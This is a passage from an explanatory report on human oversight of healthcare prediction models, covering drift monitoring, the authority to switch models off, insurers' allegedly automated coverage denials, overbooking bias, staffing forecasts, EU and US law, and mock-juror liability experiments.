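| 100 patients with badly distorted measurements | Sensitivity 69.7%, drift score 1 | Approve | Yes |
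| 25,000 corrupted records | Sensitivity 42.8%, drift score 1 | Reject | Yes |

The version trained with the distorted measurements was slightly less sensitive than the one sent for clinical review, yet the rules approved it. Afdideh and colleagues say a simpler set of rules, without the separate alarm, would have sent it for review too. They see its approval as an advantage, because an alarm about the current model makes a replacement more urgent. But its sensitivity was measured on a fixed set of test patients with normal measurements, so the test does not show that it would handle distorted ones any better than the current model. A hospital might prefer to have a person review both versions.

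The researchers designed most of these problems to produce a particular decision, so the table shows that the rules work as written. A separate test used the real differences between the two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the drift score was higher for every batch from the second hospital than for any batch from the first, but it never reached the level that triggers a response. With 200 patients it reached that level 11% of the time, and with 500 it always did. There were no false alarms. An intensive care unit with 20 new patients a week would need about 25 weeks to collect 500. A lower trigger might have worked sooner, as the average drift score for 100 patients was 0.153 for the second hospital and 0.001 for the first.

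The drift score detects only changes in the model's inputs. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with certain vital signs, the score does not move because the vital signs look the same as before, but the model's predictions for these patients are now twice as high as they should be. A hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes to find this error, and account for the fact that predictions can also look too high because staff responded to them.

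A second test, with a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, shows why a person has to review the rules AEGIS applies. From the eighth round on, AEGIS rejected every new version because it did worse on a fixed set of old scans than the last version released. Between the seventh and eleventh rounds, the score on the old scans fell from 0.74 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement with experts, while the score on incoming scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93. The newer scans may have been easier. But if a hospital's patients now resemble the newer scans, the rule could keep a better model out of use, so someone has to decide when the old test set no longer represents the patients.

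According to Newsbeast, a Greek news site, AEGIS supports decisions, but manufacturers and regulators remain responsible for approving models. Afdideh and colleagues have not measured how much work the framework would create for the people who review its results.

### Who can switch a model off

Monitoring protects patients only if someone can act on the results. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate it. In a hospital, that means a named person with this authority on every shift, and an off switch that staff have tried and can use without calling the vendor.

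Instead of switching a model off entirely, staff could raise the threshold, return to an earlier version or stop using the model for some patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a trial design in which researchers stop using a sepsis model for one group of patients if there are signs that it harms them. Those patients get standard care while the researchers retrain the model, and the trial continues unchanged for everyone else.

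A faulty model may still be better than none. Suppose a hospital has 50 deteriorating patients a week, of whom a model normally finds 30 and an old points score would find 20. If a fault means the model finds only 25, patients are still better off with it while somebody repairs it. If it finds only 10, the hospital should go back to the points score. The hospital should therefore compare the model with whatever would replace it when deciding whether to switch it off, and it has to know how the two compare before anything goes wrong.

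When a fault appears during the night, nobody will know how bad it is. In this example, for every two times staff mistakenly switched off a working model for an eight-hour shift, the hospital would find one fewer deteriorating patient. A hospital that considers this acceptable could let any senior nurse pause the model and require a committee's approval to restart it. Letting one person on a night shift change the threshold permanently would be much riskier.

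Abulibdeh and colleagues also propose community-owned governance bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems. A body that meets once a month cannot respond to a fault in the night, but it could deal with harm from a system that works as intended. Impact Pro predicted costs as its developers intended, so no nurse or doctor on a shift would have had a reason to switch it off. People who could compare how ill Black and White patients were at the same score would have had a reason to suspend it.

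## Insurance coverage, staffing and scheduling decisions

People making administrative decisions often have less information for checking a prediction than a nurse, who can examine the patient. An insurer's doctor deciding whether to pay for another week in a nursing home has only the records, and a clerk scheduling clinic appointments may have only a name and the predicted chance that the patient will not come. These decisions are also far more numerous than bedside alerts, so organisations have strong reasons to automate most of the work.

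### From a predicted stay to the last day of payment

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets members get cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so an insurer saves money when a patient's rehabilitation is shorter. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer, also owns naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit against the company, summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the program compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients, then gives a length of stay and a target discharge date.

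Suppose a model predicts a 17-day stay for an 82-year-old man with a broken hip, and a care coordinator plans his discharge for day 17. As the date approaches, the insurer decides whether he still qualifies for cover. If not, he receives written notice at least two days before payment stops, and he can then appeal, pay for himself or go home. The prediction becomes a cut-off if whoever makes that decision treats day 17 as the default and looks for reasons to depart from it, instead of asking whether the man can get to his bathroom safely.

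Even an accurate estimate of the average stay cannot show how long a particular patient needs care. If 100 similar patients stayed for 17 days on average, and 30 of them needed more than 20 days, a cut-off at day 17 would end payment too early for at least 30 people. Past stays also depend partly on how long insurers were willing to pay, so early cut-offs can shorten the stays predicted for later patients.

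The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation. According to the complaint, the insurer considered him safe to go home while a physical therapist's notes still described weak and paralysed muscles, and he spent about $150,000 on care in the year before he died. Another patient, Dale Tetzloff, was recovering from a stroke. His doctor had recommended 100 days of cover, but it stopped after 20 and an appeal extended it only to 40.

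The plaintiffs allege that employees risked dismissal if they did not keep to the predictions. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, which is about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Even if the target applied only to the average over many patients, a coordinator who obtained an extra week for one patient would have to offset it with shorter stays for others. A doctor with full authority to approve longer stays could therefore seldom receive a request for one.

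The 90% error rate, the complaint's most quoted figure, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, 180 reversals and 99,800 denials that nobody checked again. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. High reversal rates are also common across the industry. The newsletter reports that federal investigators found about 95% of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed. The figures are a reason to worry about denials in general, but they provide little evidence about nH Predict in particular.

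The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the company rejects the allegations and says only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria. The company says its clinical support team uses the tool to suggest care and help patients and families plan the next step.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the remaining dispute is whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that the predictions were inaccurate. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues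 that members paid premiums for a human review process that they did not get.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves open the central question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing does not show that the tool caused the rise, because the company may have changed other policies too. The court also accepted that naviHealth does not use the tool in inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals.

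The company had wanted the court to examine that question first, and only for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker’s. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. It must also produce the performance and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether they were free to disagree with a prediction. It must name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker’s.

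In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence about premiums. The plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let the case proceed as a class action, and no court had ruled on who or what made the decisions.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Doctors signed the disputed denials at another insurer, Cigna. Its software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. PxDx is not a predictive model, but its use raises the same question of how much review a doctor's signature represents. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors could reject claims that the software flagged as mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

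Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine tests, and that a review after treatment does not deny anyone care. A refused claim can still leave the patient with an unexpected bill, which may discourage them from having the next test.

Cigna's position has some merit if the codes alone determine the answer, because a doctor who spent three minutes on the file would reach the same one. But her signature would then add nothing, and the people who wrote the list of diagnoses would be in control. If the file contains something that could change the answer, a doctor does not have time to find it in 1.2 seconds.

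Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue as a class of three million.

### Rules that require a person to deny

Regulators and lawmakers have mostly responded by putting a clinician in the loop for denials, while leaving insurers free to approve claims automatically.

Federal rules in force since January 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances. A physician or another suitable professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. The insurer must reassess the patient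 first. Lokken's and Tetzloff's cover ended before these rules applied.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A similar Arizona law, HB 2175, took effect in July 2026.

CMS has also brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for only a few services. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model began in six states in January 2026 and covers selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Technology companies screen the requests for approval, but a clinician must make any decision not to approve payment.

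| Rule | Who must decide on a denial | What the decision must rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | The patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | The treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
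| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, case by case | Independent medical judgement, not solely a recommendation from any other source |
| WISeR | A licensed clinician with relevant expertise | Medicare's coverage criteria |

Arizona's wording seems to rule out batch denials like those ProPublica described, because the director must review each denial individually. But none of the four rules sets a minimum time for a review. An insurer could employ a qualified doctor and show her every file, but give her so many that she has no realistic chance of disagreeing with the software. The rules secure her authority, which is only one of the conditions for effective review.

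State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs found, so SB 1120 probably does not help patients when nH Predict is used in their cases. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves.

WISeR also has an incentive problem. CMS pays the technology companies a share of the spending they avert, so a company can earn more by refusing more requests. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, and providers can resubmit refused requests, but the clinician who makes the final decision still works for the company that is paid this way.

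### Overbooking patients who may not come

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some book two people into the same slot. A predictive model can choose the pairs by estimating who is least likely to come.

Suppose a clinic has 15 slots and books 20 patients. Ten of them have a 40% chance of missing the appointment and the other ten have a 10% chance, so on average 15 will come. Five slots must take two patients each, and if both arrive, one has to wait while the doctor sees the other. The clinic could put the ten high-risk patients in the shared slots, or it could choose the ten at random.

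| | High-risk patients share slots | Clinic draws lots |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients who wait | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Chance of waiting for a high-risk patient who comes | 30% | 19% |
| Chance of waiting for a low-risk patient who comes | 0% | 19% |

Using the predictions cuts the number of waits by a third, but all the remaining waits fall on patients who were rated at high risk of missing their appointments and then kept them.

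Patients often miss appointments because they have no car, paid leave or childcare. A model can pick this up from past attendance without using income or race as an input, much as the cost-based care-management model disadvantaged Black patients without using race. In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), Michele Samorani and colleagues used data from a clinic whose Black patients had higher predicted no-show rates. Under standard schedule optimisation, Black patients waited about 30% longer than others. Long waits may also discourage patients from coming next time, which would raise their predicted risk again.

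A scheduler who sees a high no-show risk can phone the patient, arrange transport, offer a video appointment, or find a time that fits around the patient's work, instead of double-booking. If she learns that the patient missed three appointments while in hospital, she can also move them to an unshared slot. These steps help individual patients, but the scheduler usually cannot change the rule that fills the shared slots. A manager can change it, for example by limiting how often the clinic double-books the same person. Samorani and colleagues tested a rule that minimises waiting for whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest, and found that it could remove most of the racial disparity in waiting times while leaving the clinic only slightly worse off.

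California's newest health AI laws apparently would not require any of this. AB 1979 protects clinicians' independent judgement when they use clinical decision support, but the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) excludes systems that book, cancel and reschedule appointments if the task needs no professional licence. A companion law, SB 503, requires developers and healthcare providers to look for biased effects, but it uses the same definition, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Neither law therefore seems to cover an overbooking model that made Black patients wait longer.

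### Predicting how many nurses a ward needs

Hospitals also predict patient demand to decide how many nurses to schedule. The software uses current admissions, planned operations, expected discharges and seasonal patterns to estimate how many patients a ward will have. It then calculates how many nurses the ward needs, based on the number of patients and how much care each needs.

Suppose a model forecasts 25 patients on a surgical ward tonight, with a 30% chance of more. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients there, so 25 patients need five nurses and a 26th would require a sixth nurse. The threshold rule for alerts applies here too. If managers consider being a nurse short four times as bad as paying for one who isn't needed, they should schedule the sixth nurse whenever the chance of needing one is above 20%. If they consider the two equally bad, the threshold is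 50%, so they would schedule only five. The forecast is the same in both cases, so nurses who disagree with the staffing level may still accept the model's forecast.

The charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, can usually assign nurses to patients, correct a patient's care rating and ask for more staff. She may know, for example, that a patient with an average rating is confused and keeps climbing out of bed. But a supervisor with a budget often has the final say on whether more staff come. In California, neither of them may let staffing fall below the legal minimum, even if a model predicts a quiet night.

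Past staffing is a poor guide to need. If a ward has always been short of nurses, software trained on its old rotas will predict that it needs few. A hospital could check for this by recording every request for extra staff, including those the supervisor refused, along with missed breaks and late medication.

Unions and hospital managers agree that clinicians should make the final decisions about patient care, but disagree about whether clinicians do so now. *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, quotes the California Hospital Association as saying that clinicians should keep the final decision, and Kaiser Permanente as saying that its tools do not make care decisions. In the article, Michelle Gutierrez Vo of the California Nurses Association says that employers are putting AI into work that belongs to nurses and doctors, and that employers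 will deny doing this.

The union National Nurses United claims that employers want to cut labour costs by replacing as many nurses as possible with AI. Hospitals are more concerned about broad legal limits. The California Hospital Association's *Legislative Scorecard 2025* (2025) lists among the association's successes that it stopped restrictions on automated tools for employment and healthcare decisions, including tools that hospitals had used for years. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and neither statement is evidence of how staffing forecasts affect patients.

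California's AB 2575, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2026, would have barred employers from punishing staff for following or rejecting clinical decision support. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union's Californian president, Sandy Reding, said that hospitals wanted machines to overrule nurses and nurses to stay quiet about it. Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Holland & Knight, he objected that its standard of proof was impractical and that the state's labour commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The bill covered only tools for clinical decisions, so it might not have protected a charge nurse who rejected a staffing forecast even if he had signed it.

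### Dismissals based on automated scores

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies to employers, including hospitals, from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used.

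National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software analyses timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer finds in the personnel file that the employee was on legally protected leave, so the employer may not use the result. The same check could keep a nurse from losing her job over protected leave.

The law might not always lead to such a useful check, because it lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that the software used. A second look at the timecards would only confirm that the nurse was absent. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", so lawyers will probably argue about when it applies. But once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely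 on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a hospital.

SB 947 does not require human review of ordinary scheduling. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 covered decisions about work hours and schedules, according to Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025). Under the version he signed, a nurse gains no right to human review when a forecast changes her shifts, though she would if software marked her for dismissal after she missed them.

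### How administrative review differs from bedside care

| | Bedside alert | Insurance denial | Overbooking | Nurse staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About two alerts per hospital per day at Kaiser Permanente | 3.2 million by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 | Potentially every appointment | Every ward and shift |
| Time per case | Usually minutes, with a chance to examine the patient | From 1.2 seconds in the PxDx report to a full reading of the file | Often none | A short discussion before the shift |
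| Reviewer's incentives | To avoid harm and blame, and to limit time spent on false alerts | The employer may save money if she denies | To keep the doctor busy | The supervisor must stay within a budget |
| Chance to object | The patient or family can ask staff to look again | Formal appeal, sometimes after payment has stopped | Usually only a complaint afterwards | Nurses can object, but patients seldom know about the forecast |

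Bedside staff also find out about some of their mistakes. If a nurse dismisses an alert and the patient deteriorates, she or a colleague will see it that night. An insurer's doctor who wrongly ends payment may never hear what happened unless the patient appeals.

Appeals uncover only some of these errors, and they best protect the patients most determined to pursue them. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage members appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million denials in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. A patient may be too sick to appeal, and in Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025), the UnitedHealth plaintiffs describe repeated denials that wore patients down while their health got worse.

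An insurer could look for errors that appeal statistics miss by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. If the doctors found that 80 out of 400 were wrong, the true share would probably be between 16% and 24%. An insurer with 100,000 such denials would then have wrongly refused to pay for the care of roughly 20,000 patients.

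## Legal duties and liability

Laws on insurance denials mostly specify who must make the decision, while laws on clinical tools also cover what that person must be able to do and what the hospital must provide. Safety laws set these requirements before any harm occurs, and liability law determines who pays afterwards. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains how the two are connected. A law that requires a doctor to oversee a model also makes it easier to blame her for the model's errors.

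### Which predictive tools are high-risk in the EU

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A healthcare model can fall into this class in two ways.

One way for an AI system to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act is to be a medical device that needs an independent check before sale. EU device law generally requires this check for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a machine-learning model that predicts deterioration would normally be high-risk. The NEWS2 early warning score probably would not be, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

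The other is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes triage of emergency patients, public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services, the pricing of health insurance, and employers' use of software to promote or dismiss staff. A forecast of how many nurses a ward needs does not clearly match any of these uses. *The EU AI Act* gives appointment scheduling as an example of minimal risk, for which the Act sets no specific requirements. An overbooking model might therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties, even if it made some patients wait longer.

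These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers had planned to start with the Annex III uses in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the dates, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study cited by *The EU AI Act* felt ready for their obligations.

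### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly addressed to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things:

| Article 14 | Example on the surgical ward |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | A nurse knows that the score is unreliable without a recent blood count |
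| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the score was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | A doctor knows that 11% is a risk of deterioration, not the benefit of a treatment |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The doctor leaves the patient alone and records why |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A senior nurse turns off automatic paging, and staff go back to a points score |

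Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, could be enough. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for medical predictions.

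Article 26 sets the duties of deployers, which include hospitals that use a high-risk system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell staff and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

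A hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. But a malpractice case can begin years after the treatment. If the hospital has deleted its logs by then, a doctor may be unable to prove what score she saw or which data were missing from it.

The two articles cover knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene, but neither mentions time, the fourth condition for effective review. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys a decision support system shown in research to outperform doctors. The clinic tells its doctors to check the system's suggestions instead of doing full assessments, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors could have training, authority and a working off switch, and still approve nearly every suggestion because they are in a hurry. A regulator might decide that "necessary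 support" includes enough time, but a hospital cannot tell from the Act how much time is enough.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. People subject to such automated decisions can also obtain meaningful information about the logic involved.

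In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by involving a human in a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated such scores, but it treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

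The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also worried that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the bank about the logic behind the score, and the bank would not know it.

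The same reasoning could apply to healthcare. Suppose a company scores patients for a health insurer, and the insurer's reviewers refuse rehabilitation to 98 of every 100 patients who score below a cut-off. The score largely determines the outcome, although a person signs each refusal. If the reviewers examined each patient's notes and refused only 60 of the 100, the company could more easily argue that the reviewers made the decisions. However, the judgment concerned loans and gives no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong.

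The judgment does not help a patient whose doctor reviewed the case properly. In most clinical uses a clinician formally makes the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) calls this a paradox, because the oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

The AI Act partly fills this gap. Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the decision. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, although Ankolekar describes it as applying to high-risk systems in general. A patient whom triage software put at the back of an emergency queue could therefore ask for an explanation. The woman on the surgical ward probably could not, if the model that scored her at 11% is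 high-risk only because it is a medical device.

A patient can ask her doctor for an explanation, but the doctor may not have one. In Ankolekar's example, software reports an 87% probability of cancer and gives the radiologist a heat map of the scan, but the radiologist cannot tell from either why it predicts cancer. Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation would cover the system's recommendation, its confidence and what that means in practice, its known weaknesses for particular groups, and the alternatives. A hospital could prepare most of this in advance for each model and test it by asking patients what they understood.

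### Decision support and device regulation in the US

In the United States, the possibility of human review helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a tool at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
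2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition concerns how the developer intends people to use the software and what the software shows them. It does not require anyone to measure whether doctors review the basis or catch errors when they do. The experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt both. A developer can therefore meet the condition by providing a clear list of inputs and a summary of the evidence, even if a doctor with forty ratings to sign never reads them.

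The FDA interpreted the exemption strictly in its 2022 guidance, which said that exempt software should offer a professional several options instead of one specific instruction. The guidance excluded software for urgent decisions and listed an alert for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, as an example of a device. In practice, similar products have been treated differently. The FDA cleared eCART, a deterioration model, but Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that the Epic Sepsis Model went into use as decision support without clearance. Each hospital that used the Epic model had to judge for itself whether it was safe.

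In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program that recommends the only suitable drug for a patient would not have to list unsuitable alternatives to qualify. Urgency remains an obstacle to the exemption, because a professional who must act within minutes is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

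*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is also considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk. If each side left monitoring to the other, drift could go unnoticed.

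### Discrimination by decision support tools

American hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and simple flowcharts. Since May 2025, organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

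A hospital that followed the rule would probably find an old kidney-function formula that adjusts for race. It might not find a model like Impact Pro, which did not use race as an input. The general ban would still cover such a model, but someone would first have to notice the disparity. The rule applies only to tools that support clinical decisions, not to scheduling and staffing software.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity. The decision left the other duties on decision support tools in place.

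### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must usually show that the doctor's care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused harm. Few precedents address how an AI output affects that judgement, so the best available evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes the main study, which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It had 1,334 participants, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Each read about a radiologist who was being sued over a missed abnormality on a CT scan, either a brain bleed that led to permanent brain damage or a lung cancer that led to the patient's death. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the plaintiff.

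| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and participants learned how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist had missed an abnormality that AI flagged, support for the plaintiff was about 17 percentage points higher in the first case and 14 points higher in the second than when no AI was used. When AI had also missed the abnormality, the radiologist gained little protection, and the small differences from using no AI could be due to chance. A hospital that introduces AI may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk when they disagree with it, without reducing the risk much when they agree.

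Information about the AI's errors removed the effect in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The relevant figure is the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong (one minus the positive predictive value). If nine out of ten flags are false alarms, a radiologist has a good reason to dismiss one that looks wrong to her. A hospital that measures this rate on its own patients therefore also collects evidence that may help its doctors in court.

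The participants read short summaries and answered alone, whereas a real jury hears witnesses from both sides and discusses the case. The AI was also right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist, so the experiment does not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy.

Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes another experiment, which looked at treatment decisions. Researchers asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who had either accepted or rejected AI advice to give standard or non-standard care. They concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to depart from standard care are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think. Both experiments suggest that a doctor may face less blame if she does what the AI recommends.

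Jurors may also blame doctors more than the organisations involved. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, regulators, or the health systems that adopted the technology.

### How liability can discourage overrides

The threshold rule shows how fear of a lawsuit can change a doctor's decisions. Suppose a missed brain bleed is 19 times as bad for patients as an unnecessary follow-up scan. A scan is then worthwhile if the probability of a bleed is above 5%. But if a radiologist also fears being sued, she might count a missed bleed as 49 times as bad and order a scan whenever the probability is above 2%. Patients whose risk is between 2% and 5% will then have scans that on average do them more harm than good. Bernstein calls such precautions "defensive medicine" and warns that they can raise costs and make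 patients anxious.

An AI flag increases a radiologist's legal risk because it leaves a record. A radiologist who missed a faint shadow that the AI had not flagged could say that other competent radiologists would have missed it too. If the AI did flag it, the patient's lawyer can show that she was warned, even if she had correctly dismissed the last 50 similar warnings.

Nurses cannot accept every early-warning alert, because so many are false that responding to them all would mean neglecting other patients. They might instead protect themselves from liability by writing longer notes or passing every doubtful alert to a doctor. A nurse who expects a lawyer to read her reasons for overriding an alert may also choose the safest option from the menu of reasons, and the hospital will then learn less about what is wrong with the model.

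Radiologists may be blamed less for a missed finding if they review the scan twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up experiment with the brain-bleed case, in which the radiologist again missed a bleed that AI had flagged. 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault after a single review of the scan, done once the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% after two reviews.

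The patient was harmed in both versions, so the second review improved only how the radiologist's conduct looked. A second review might also help real patients, but the experiments in which doctors gave an answer before seeing the AI's had mixed results. If it added two minutes per scan, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would need two more hours, which could use up the time the AI was meant to save.

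### Proposals to move liability away from doctors

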